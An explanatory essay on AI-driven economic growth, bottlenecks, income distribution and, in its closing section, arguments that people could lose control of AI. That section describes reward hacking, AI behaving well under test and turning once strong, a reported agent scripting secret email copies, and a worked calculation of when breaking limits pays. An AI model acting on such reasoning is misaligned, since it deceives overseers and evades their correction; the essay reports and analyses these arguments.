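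In Jones's account, the bottlenecks that delay abundance may also bring some of the risks forward, because a chain fails if any one link fails. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would be much too narrow to transform the economy, but it could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Spending on computers fits his argument. According to the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), the transcript of a talk by Jones, this spending rose from about 2.5 to 3.1 per cent of American GDP during the 1990s, then fell to about 2 per cent over the next 25 years. The share fell even as computers spread everywhere, because their price fell faster than their number rose. At a share of 2 per cent and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free computing would raise output by only about 2 per cent if people kept using it for the same tasks.

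But they wouldn't keep using it for the same tasks. If the elasticity is 0.5 and nobody finds new uses for computers, a hundredfold fall in their price cuts their share of spending to about a tenth. Over those 25 years the cost of computing fell enormously, but computers' share of spending fell by only about a third. Either computers were taking over new tasks, or substitution was easier than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. Both possibilities weaken the bottleneck argument as applied to general-purpose AI.

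Jones built his simulations with Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), a preliminary paper whose numbers may change, finds that within individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. The gains from automation come mainly from moving tasks from workers, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributes about half of past growth to automation.

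Jones and Tonetti's scenarios vary a lot. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a result in which AI makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, which assumes "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger himself expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. So even a model in which weak links strongly limit growth can produce growth several times the long-run American rate, if machines improve fast enough.

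### How quickly the remaining tasks disappear

In the two-group example, the human half of the economy never shrinks, but in Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, machines take over more tasks every year. In Trammell and Korinek's version of that model, output grows at a steady rate if machines are plentiful and take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year. This is one possible explanation for steady growth during two centuries of automation.

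With an elasticity of 0.5, output grows about twice as fast as the set of human tasks shrinks. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year, close to the historical rate. If they take over 5 per cent, output grows by about 11 per cent, and if they take over 12 or 13 per cent, it grows by about 30 per cent, the usual threshold for explosive growth. Growth accelerates if the percentage of remaining tasks taken over each year keeps rising.

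Suppose that machines eventually do all but 5 per cent of what people do now and can never do the rest. If everyone moved to the remaining tasks, output could rise 400-fold before it levelled off, which would take about 23 years at 30 per cent a year. If nobody could move, the limit would be 20-fold, reached in about 11 years at the same rate. With an elasticity of 0.25 and full movement, the limit would be about 54-fold. A permanent bottleneck limits how long an explosion lasts, but prevents one only if the tasks machines can't do are a large part of the economy or if machines take over the others slowly.

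The pace is hard to predict, partly because people keep creating new tasks. Trammell and Korinek point out that lists of present occupations may make full automation look closer than it is, since no list from a century ago included web developers or data scientists. They add that new tasks still draw on a finite set of human abilities, so machines that had all of those abilities could do the new tasks too.

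### What the economic data show

William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), searched economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth. Prices and shares of spending show how easily one input replaces another. When computing gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if it is a good substitute for everything else, because buyers switch to it heavily, and falls if it is a poor substitute. In an economy approaching a singularity, computers should therefore make up a rapidly growing share of capital, capital should take a growing share of income, and output should grow faster.

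According to Trammell and Korinek, he found none of this on the scale that an approaching singularity would require. Labour and capital were still complements, growth wasn't rising, and information technology's share of the capital stock wasn't rising sharply. Capital's share of income had risen a little, but other causes could easily explain that. Work in progress by one of the two reviewers extends the analysis to 2025 and reaches the same conclusions. It also finds little evidence of explosive growth in the supply chains of robots and computers, where machines that make machines should appear first.

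These tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way in 2025, but weaker evidence about the following decade. If AI first transforms AI research, as in the software loop, its effect on national output could stay small until shortly before AI can do most other work. Trammell and Korinek say that in this version of the singularity, economic statistics would give almost no advance warning. Nordhaus's method works better for gradual automation of production, in which capital's share of income should rise for years before growth becomes explosive.

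### A network of research sectors

Most models of the software loop leave out the rest of the economy, but *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it. In its model, research takes place in several sectors, such as software and hardware. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive or automate part of it. Ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback among the sectors is strong enough to overcome this.

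The feedback has a technological part and an economic part. In the technological part, better software helps design better chips, which run more AI researchers, who improve the software. In the economic part, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research.

An example shows how sectors that would each fade alone can accelerate together (the figures are illustrative):

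1. Software improves by 1 per cent. The better software helps to find a further 0.8 per cent, that brings another 0.64 per cent, and so on. The gains fade but add up to 5 per cent.
2. Each 1 per cent of better software leads to chips that are 0.3 per cent better, so chips improve by 1.5 per cent.
3. Each 1 per cent of better chips leads to 0.8 per cent better software, so software gains another 1.2 per cent.

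The original 1 per cent improvement in software has led to a further 1.2 per cent, and the next round will be larger still. If AI were less useful to chip designers, so that each 1 per cent of better software improved chips by only 0.2 per cent, the further improvement would be just 0.8 per cent and progress would fade. Higher output could then make progress speed up again by paying for more research. If that research added 0.06 per cent to software for each 1 per cent of better software, the further improvement would total 1.1 per cent.

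So when the software loop is already close to the threshold, modest automation in other sectors can take the whole system past it. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

Trammell and Korinek's review gives a simpler condition for explosive growth, which shows how much the economic loop contributes. Suppose that machines do all research, output pays for the machines, and capital's share of income stays constant. Better technology then raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. If capital earns a third of income, a 1 per cent gain in technology eventually raises output by 1.5 per cent. Growth becomes explosive if λ/β is greater than labour's share of income. The table compares that threshold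 with the economy-wide estimate of λ/β, which is one third, and with Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, which is three fifths. Theirs is higher because it removes the effect of less able people entering research as the profession grows. Copies of a single AI system would avoid that effect.

| Capital's share of income | λ/β has to exceed | Is 0.33 enough? | Is 0.6 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third, roughly as now | 0.67 | No | No |
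| One half | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.95, with the rest going to resources | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

On either estimate, even fully automated research would not cause explosive growth at today's capital share. As machines take over more production and capital's share rises, the return to research needed for explosive growth falls. With production almost fully automated, nearly any return is enough. The estimated returns are much higher for software or chips alone, although progress in other industries may explain part of the figure for chips. How explosive growth in the whole economy looks therefore depends on whether AI and chips keep improving as they have or their returns to research fall to the lower levels found elsewhere.

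### What the six-year result depends on

The simulation begins after AI has taken over all software research. By August 2026, Anthropic had reported no part of its research that ran without human involvement, so the six years had not started. Automating the last few per cent of the research could also take longer than the rest, since AI agents have done worst at choosing questions and judging results.

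Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. The calculations above show that this can be true, because human tasks limit output less and less if their number shrinks quickly. But their argument then depends on how fast machines learn to do tasks rather than how hard the tasks are to substitute, and nobody has measured that speed for the tasks that will remain. Laboratory trials, construction and court approvals may not speed up when software does.

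Anton Korinek, one of the four authors, also co-wrote a paper with a nearly opposite result for the near future. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, finds that faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, even in its most extreme scenario. In its model, physical tasks hold research back. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce a singularity, and the paper describes its research effects as a probable lower bound. Comparing the two papers shows that much of the explosive result comes from those feedback links and little from automated research alone.

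The estimates of λ/β are another weak point. The usual method, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes, infers the ratio from past growth rates but can't determine λ or β separately. In the earlier worked example, with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, the singularity arrived after 6.3 years. With λ at 0.15 and β at 0.1, the ratio is the same but the singularity would take about 29 years. Ten times as many researchers would make progress 5.6 times as fast in the first case and only 1.4 times as fast in the second. If research is hard to divide among many workers, people could have decades to prepare for an explosion even when the ratio implies that one will happen.

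Trammell and Korinek raise a related doubt. Some knowledge comes only from making and using things, such as how a new battery ages in real cars. If research needs this knowledge, even a vast number of AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply it. Growth could still accelerate, because a larger economy generates more experience, but AI research could no longer get far ahead of production.

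Ord's argument about generation times also applies here, so it is better to interpret the six years as the time by which growth in the model would have become extremely fast, rather than as the time when output would become infinite.

### Forecasts and their conditions

Most economists who have made numerical forecasts expect much slower growth. A 2026 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). The median respondent in each group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. Typical official and private forecasts are 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run.

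The economists and experts also forecast growth for three scenarios, in which AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks and compress years of research into days or months, and robots can help in any home or factory. A system counts only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. Even so, the experts forecast growth of around 4 per cent, and the economists forecast 3.5 per cent by 2050. America grew at such rates after the Second World War.

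That forecast is surprisingly low for a world with such machines. If growth averaged 3.5 per cent instead of 2 from 2030 to 2050, output would end up about 34 per cent higher. In the two-group equation, unlimited output in tasks that take just a quarter of spending would raise total output by about as much. The economists must therefore expect very tight bottlenecks, very slow adoption or both. Respondents were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and that regulation or social norms could delay its use. Economists who explained their overall forecasts mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses and shortages of infrastructure.

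There is strong historical evidence for slow adoption. In his San Francisco talk, Jones noted that electricity and computers each took decades to affect the whole economy, because firms had to redesign factories and reorganise work around them. American income per person stayed close to its 2 per cent trend throughout. Electricity could not redesign the factories, but AI that surpassed people at most tasks could do much of the reorganising itself, so past delays may be a poor guide to the rapid scenario. Jones admitted to a bias towards the pessimistic case, yet he found it persuasive that AI could change the economy profoundly over 25 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) discusses his 2026 article and stresses the medium term, in which AI adds little to growth.

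Korinek and colleagues assume how much work AI will do by 2030 and calculate the effect on output, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, and American GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, it is 8.3 per cent higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP is 32 per cent higher and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. Most of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

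Korinek and colleagues don't present the three scenarios as predictions or assign them probabilities. They also asked 10,980 American adults how soon AI would master various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. The median answers produced roughly the "substantial" scenario. This shows that fairly ordinary expectations about AI can imply a noticeably larger economy within four years, though the general public is no authority on how fast AI will progress.

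At 15 per cent a year, the American economy would double in five years. The model produces this rate even though Charles Jones, the economist most closely associated with weak links, helped build it. But the rate is only half the threshold for explosive growth, and it describes one year of a rapid transition. In a model of this kind, output grows quickly while machines are taking over tasks and slows again if they stop, so 15 per cent could be an early stage of an explosion or the peak of a single large gain.

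Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they expected different economic effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. This contradicts a view Cunningham put forward in 2025. The average economist already gave a 61 per cent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Better evidence of what AI can do would therefore leave much of the argument unsettled. Settling it would require evidence on how fast firms adopt AI, how easily they can work around the tasks it can't do, and how quickly those tasks disappear.

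Other forecasts that Karger and colleagues review vary even more widely. Daron Acemoglu calculates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it can affect are low in value or can't yet be automated reliably. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI becomes able to replace human labour broadly. The two estimates are compatible, since Acemoglu's covers the next few years of limited automation, while Erdil and Besiroglu's covers a century in which machines might do almost everything.

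Robots account for much of the gap between the near and the distant forecasts. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects only cognitive work and leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. In Trammell and Korinek's review, the surest route to very fast growth is automating production, which requires machines that can also do physical work, including making more machines.

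## Who would receive the abundance?

Suppose machines raise output tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 per cent. Workers used to receive 6 of every 10 units the economy produced, and now receive 5 of every 100. Average income has risen tenfold, but total wages have fallen by a sixth, and the other 95 units go to the owners of machines, buildings and land.

If output rose from 10 units to 100 while total wages fell from 6 units to 5, people who live on wages alone would be worse off in an economy ten times as rich. Transferring 1 of the other 95 units to them would restore their old income, so preventing poverty would cost little. Restoring workers' old 60 per cent share would take a transfer of 55 units, more than half of total output.

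Wages can rise even if workers' share of output shrinks. If output rose a hundredfold, from 10 units to 1,000, a 5 per cent share would be 50 units, about eight times what workers had before.

### Why wages could rise and then fall

Suppose a surveyor measures sites, draws plans and settles disputes between neighbours. When machines take over the measuring and drawing, she can spend all her time on disputes, and cheaper building leads to more of them, so her pay may rise. Once machines can settle disputes too, she has no task left that only a person can do, and her pay falls to the cost of having machines do the same work.

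In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist on an advisory council at Anthropic, calculates where wages end up if artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any job given enough computing power, which here includes the energy and machinery for physical work. Workers then earn the value of the computing that would replace them. If replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes computing that could otherwise produce $20 worth of goods, a bookkeeper earns $20 an hour. No employer would pay more, and competition keeps the wage from falling lower, because each hour of human work frees $20 worth of computing.

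More computing raises output but not this wage, so labour's share approaches zero. If AI also does the science, better technology raises wages too, but more slowly than output. If computing grows by 30 per cent a year and β is 3, in line with the economy-wide estimate, Restrepo's equations give annual growth of 10 per cent in wages and 40 per cent in output.

Labour's share of income could shrink quickly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that there is capacity for 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026. If that capacity kept doubling every ten months, it would match 8 billion people in about eight years, and Restrepo's formula would then give labour half of all income. Labour's share would fall to 5 per cent within another four years. This is a fast case because it assumes that machines can already do every job and ignores the time needed to build robots.

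Restrepo also shows that total wages can't fall below their old level if labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. If they did, workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AGI and working as they did before. The fall from 6 to 5 in the example therefore requires another scarce input, such as land or energy, which the zone would need and its members would have to outbid the owners of the machines to get. By the same reasoning, the sum of wages and income from such inputs can't fall, so if land is the scarce input and workers lose 1 unit, landowners gain at least 1.

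Equipment can be scarce in the same way. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, better robots lead investors to move money out of the tools that people use. If a third of the income from production that uses human workers goes to equipment owners, workers' productivity has to grow at least half as fast as the robots' to keep wages from falling. If robots improve by 10 per cent a year, workers' productivity has to grow by at least 5 per cent a year, well above the historical rate.

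In simulations by Korinek and Suh, wages rise, then fall and stay low. The early rise is robust, but the final level can't be determined from existing data. Much depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If land earns 5 per cent of income and only machines improve, wages keep rising as long as this elasticity is below 20. If land earned 20 per cent, the elasticity would have to be below 5.

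### Who owns the machines

The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future. Until now, extra machines have needed people to run them, so returns fell and wages rose as equipment accumulated. Machines that run themselves would remove this check on concentration. If two families started with equal fortunes, and one fortune grew by 20 per cent a year and the other by 15, the first would be about eight times as large after 50 years.

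Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half hold 1 per cent. Much of the poorer half's wealth is in houses, which don't help make robots. The Gini coefficient for incomes is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. Trammell and Patel suggest that the American figure could rise from 0.42 to about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63.

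If the 95 units were divided in the same way as public shares, the poorest half would still receive about 1 unit of capital income. That equals the total fall in wages, so the poorest half as a group would come out ahead, although the roughly two in five Americans who own no shares would not.

Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by importing equipment for an underused workforce, but this would stop helping once machines could work anywhere. Some could sell natural resources, but these earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

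Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. He argues that this would require capital to grow forever, unless machines replace people perfectly. Investors add machines only while the return covers wear, obsolescence and the reward they want for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent, machines have to earn 33 per cent a year, however many already exist. If more machines would earn less than that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent.

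Machines that could copy themselves in about a year, as in Binder's estimates, might earn that much for a long time, but a shortage of land or energy could eventually push their return below that level. The difference would matter greatly to workers. If labour's share were 20 per cent of the tenfold economy, they would receive 20 units, more than three times their original wages.

### Ownership, taxes and transfers

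The table shows what different amounts of redistribution would do in the example, if workers own nothing and output stays at 100.

| Workers also receive | Their total income | Compared with the original 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.8 times |
| 1 per cent of output | 6 | The same |
| All income from land and resources, at 5 per cent of output | 10 | 1.7 times |
| A fifth of the other 90 units | 23 | 3.8 times |
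| Enough to restore labour's 60 per cent share | 60 | 10 times |

An advantage of taxing land is that owners can't move it abroad or produce less of it. Trammell and Patel object that the tax can't raise more than the land earns, and that assessors struggle to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system. Because of that limit on revenue, the tax would be too small to contain inequality, but the table shows that it could more than make up for lost wages. It could also raise more later, if robot factories and solar panels filled the available space and a larger share of income went to resources.

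Taxing capital could raise far more, but Albrecht objects that workers may end up paying. If savers insist on 5 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax means machines must earn 10 per cent before tax. Investors build fewer machines until the return rises that far, and workers with fewer machines earn less. This is a serious problem while people and machines still work together. Once machines replace people completely, having fewer machines slows growth but need not lower wages.

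That cost compounds. In the earlier example of an automated economy, reinvesting 30 per cent of output produced growth of 20 per cent a year. If a tax reduced reinvestment to 25 per cent, growth would be 15 per cent, and after 20 years the economy would be less than half the size it would have been without the tax. At that point, workers would still get about twice as much from a quarter of the smaller economy as from a twentieth of the larger one, but after about 38 years the twentieth would be worth more.

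Owners could also move their capital to countries that don't tax it. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors put all their returns into the lower-tax of two countries, that country would have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade with a 5 per cent return, but within a year with a 100 per cent return. It might then grow too powerful for other countries to sanction, so Trammell and Patel want a global tax, though they admit it would be hard to agree on one. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, but it also wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating.

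Broad ownership would give people capital directly. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource and distributing what it earns. Trammell and Patel consider grants at birth, with heavy taxes on large inheritances, and easier ways for small savers to pool their money. The main difficulty is keeping ownership broad. People who sold their shares and spent the proceeds would not earn enough from work to buy them back, and neither would their children. Trammell and Patel say governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, which would make it more like a pension than ordinary property.

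Public transfers avoid that problem because people can't sell next year's payment in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz find that even if machines come to dominate human labour, taxes that don't distort people's choices could, under plausible conditions, compensate the losers. But a government can only tax gains that pass through markets. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) warns that AI may deliver much of its value as free or very cheap services, as phones did. In 1963 MIT paid about $3.1 million for a computer far weaker than a phone that now costs a few hundred dollars. People would still need money for rent even if such services cost them little.

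### Could people keep these rights?

All of these remedies work only if the government keeps enforcing them. Workers can now withhold labor that the rest of society needs. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that after AGI nobody would miss their work. A state with robot soldiers could also suppress a revolt without its citizens' cooperation.

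Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They argue that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because taxes would no longer have to preserve people's incentive to work hard. They also argue that people can have power through their ability to cause damage, even if their labor isn't needed. A reader's objection to this second argument, in a comment on their essay, seems stronger than the argument itself. The reader argues that engineered viruses endanger people much more than they endanger computers, and that a state has a reason to restrict a population that can threaten it.

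Pensions are some evidence that votes can protect an income without work. But retired people live in states that still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so their pensions provide little evidence about a state that needs none of these. If bargaining power matters, people are more likely to win secure shares or transfers before machines replace them than afterwards.

In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi complains that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One such assumption here is that people would still own the machines. The reader who objected to the bioweapons argument expects AI systems to end up with the capital, because they would know more than human investors about new forms of it. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything yet remains subject to human control and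 today's property law. Tax policy would be of little use if people lost control of the machines.

### What would stay scarce

Thompson also asks why it would matter who owns the robots if they could satisfy everyone's material wants. Ownership might matter very little for food, clothing and medicine, but it would matter for anything machines can't make more of, such as a house by a particular beach. If total income rises tenfold and people keep spending the same fraction of it on desirable places, those places will cost ten times as much. Wages fall by a sixth in the original example, so an hour's work would buy only a twelfth as much of those places as before.

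Status is scarce by definition, since not everyone can be above average. Thompson argues that people judge their lives by comparing them with other people's, and that social media has made them feel poorer by showing them how the rich live. Ending poverty would not end this disappointment, and extreme inequality could worsen it.

Human attention would also remain limited, which could support wages. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's list of services that customers may still want from a person, including childcare, sport, the arts and religion. They add that motor vehicles replaced horses for most work, but total spending on horses never approached zero. Thompson expects AI art to make human art more valuable.

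The value of this work depends on how much people choose to spend on it. In the tenfold economy, wages of 5 units are 5 per cent of all income. If customers spent 10 per cent of all income on human carers, performers and craftspeople, wages would be 10 units. If they kept spending that percentage, wages would grow as fast as output.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for human service is unlimited. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human therapists, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether people would still insist on a human. If enough computing can always make up for the missing human touch, the cost of that computing limits what a human therapist can earn. Some jobs might stay human only because so many people want to do them that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile. Trammell and Korinek conclude that economic theory can't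 predict the prices of such services.

### Life without necessary work

Restrepo thinks people would lose more than money. Work has also given them evidence that their efforts improve other people's lives, and in his view AGI would break that connection even for people who kept their jobs and were paid well.

Thompson answers that people would still want one another's company, courtship and creative work. The two views are partly compatible, because a child can miss a parent whom the economy doesn't need. But being wanted by a few people differs from contributing to strangers' living standards, and someone without close relationships might be left with no one who relies on them.

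FAI raises the possibility of a "leisure shock", in which entertainment becomes so good that people give up work, harming their relationships and future wellbeing. It cites Aguiar and co-authors (2021), who link better video games to young men working less. That is evidence that entertainment can compete with work, but not that life without work would be bad for most people. Studies of unemployment can't show whether it would be either, since people who lose their jobs today usually lose income too, and most of the people around them still work.

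## Why might people lose control of machines that build their successors?

Taxes, shares and transfers can spread what machines produce only while people are able to direct the machines. Several writers argue that people could lose that ability by accident, because of the way developers train AI. In outline, the argument is:

1. AI systems become able to plan and act strategically, well enough to gain real power in the world.
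2. Training gives some of them aims that nobody intended.
3. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so these systems try to get both.
4. People notice too late, or they notice and can't correct the systems.

Recursive self-improvement would strengthen the argument, though the argument doesn't require it. Machines that improve themselves could gain strategic ability sooner, leave people less time to notice a problem, and pass unintended aims on to their successors.

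### Four versions of the argument

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) asked whether a system would still behave as intended after improving itself many times. His answer draws on the theory of rational choice that von Neumann helped to found. Suppose a machine would pay a small fee to swap steel for copper, another to swap copper for tin, and another to swap tin for steel. After three trades it has its steel back but has lost three fees. Omohundro argued that a machine that examined its own design would remove such flaws and end up acting as if it were maximising a single consistent score. He derived four drives from this: efficiency, self-preservation, the acquisition of resources, and creativity.

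*The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have certain drives "unless explicitly counteracted". The paper warns designers about these drives but leaves open whether they can counteract them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom split the argument into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final aim, so a very clever machine need not have good intentions. The second is that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final aims. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises this as meaning that all advanced AIs will pursue those intermediate aims, but that doesn't follow. A machine might not seize resources it could use, because it also aims to follow instructions or because the attempt would probably fail.

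Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) relies less on rapid self-improvement or on one actor coming to dominate the world, and does not assume that AI maximises a score. He considers systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or persuasion, and that plan using an understanding of the world. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

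| Carlsmith's premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65 per cent |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80 per cent |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40 per cent |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65 per cent |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40 per cent |
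| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent |

Multiplying the probabilities of all six premises gives about 5 per cent. If the first two premises are treated as certain, the other four give about 10 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are close to certain that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, as they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play. They therefore don't multiply probabilities. Carlsmith allows a good chance that developers get the AI's aims right, and a better than even chance that people contain the damage if they don't, but Yudkowsky and Soares see little hope of either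 with current techniques.

### Does automated research need an agent?

K. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), doubted that automating research requires a machine with aims of its own. Research consists of many tasks, and a separate AI service could do each of them. In the software loop, one service could propose a filter for the training data, another could run the comparison, and another could look for new faults. Each would have a specific job, a budget and a deadline, and no goals for what happened afterwards. Together the services could improve AI systems, including one another, while people decided what to build with the results.

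If Drexler is right, recursive self-improvement can advance far without the strategic planner that the argument assumes. Gwern Branwen's earlier essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), gives a reason to doubt that companies would build AI without such a planner. It argues that competition favours agents, because a system that chooses its own next step does more useful work than one that waits for instructions, and it can also choose what to learn from.

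The companies have moved in Branwen's direction. Anthropic measures its progress partly by how much research Claude can complete from a general instruction, and OpenAI wants an automated researcher. This is evidence of what companies prefer to build, but Drexler's alternative might still work. Anyone who chose it would have to accept the extra effort of dividing up the work and checking each part.

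### Aims that nobody intended

Developers shape an AI system's aims indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, and training strengthens whatever produced the reward. Suppose a coding system earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests. It would earn the same reward whether it aimed to write correct programs, to make the tests pass or to satisfy whoever was checking. Developers can tell these aims apart only when they lead to different behaviour, for instance when the system finds a way to pass the tests with a program that doesn't work. If such tricks earn rewards during training, the system also learns to look for them.

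Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified rewards. It found less evidence that they carry a wrong aim into new situations, and no public example of a misaligned system seeking power.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food. People inherited a taste for sweetness and then invented sweeteners with no calories. They argue that a capable AI might similarly satisfy the aims it acquired in training in ways its developers never imagined and would hate. But developers can, to some extent, inspect an AI's internals, choose what it learns from and retrain it if the result is wrong, none of which evolution could do with brains. The comparison shows that selecting for behaviour can produce unexpected aims, but it is weak evidence of how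 far those aims will be from the intended ones when developers are watching for the difference.

Corrections can also have side effects. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

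Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect ordinary commercial caution to catch most bad aims. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nobody gives a system control of anything important until it has proved reliable in less critical work, and that a system that took its orders too literally would fail at that earlier stage.

This reasoning is convincing for systems that fail openly. Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* that a system with bad aims might behave well while it was weak, because bad behaviour would get it corrected or shut down. To do so, it would need to tell whether it was being tested, and Hadshar lists this awareness among the argument's preconditions. If a system can tell, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

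### Do most aims favour seeking power?

Suppose a machine can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its aims rank the ten outcomes at random, the top-ranked outcome will require it to keep running nine times out of ten. If it could choose among 999 outcomes by running, that would rise to 999 times in a thousand. Turner and colleagues formalised this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), proving that, in a broad class of simplified environments, most possible reward functions make it best to keep options open.

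The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He too gave an agent random desires and worked out which choices those desires would favour. The agent tended to leave less to chance, preserve its existing desires and keep more choices available later, but it had no general tendency towards the other items on the list, such as acquiring resources. A random ranking of possible worlds is as likely to put a world with few resources at the top as one with many. Gallow concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad has also argued, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, that theorems about power-seeking fall short of what the argument for catastrophe needs.

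Nobody trains an AI system to have random aims, which weakens the arguments on both sides. Companies want AI that finishes research projects, earns money or raises a score, and more computing power, money and time usually help with such aims. The tendency to acquire resources may therefore be stronger in commercial systems than in Gallow's systems with randomly chosen aims. But companies also train their systems to accept correction, and nobody can tell how often that training fails by counting possible aims.

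A machine that would benefit from more power may still do better to stay within its limits, because an attempt to break them could fail. Say it has a 60 per cent chance of achieving its aim within those limits. If it tries to break them, the chance rises to 95 per cent if the attempt succeeds, but drops to zero if the attempt fails and people shut the machine down. The attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than 63 per cent likely to succeed (60 divided by 95). If the machine has a 90 per cent chance within its limits, the attempt has to be about 95 per cent likely to succeed.

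On this account, a machine may cooperate while it is weak and stop when it becomes stronger, even if its aims haven't changed. People can encourage cooperation by giving machines achievable tasks, and discourage rebellion by making it hard for one to succeed. A machine that doesn't weigh the risks properly would rebel too early and fail, which would at least give people a warning.

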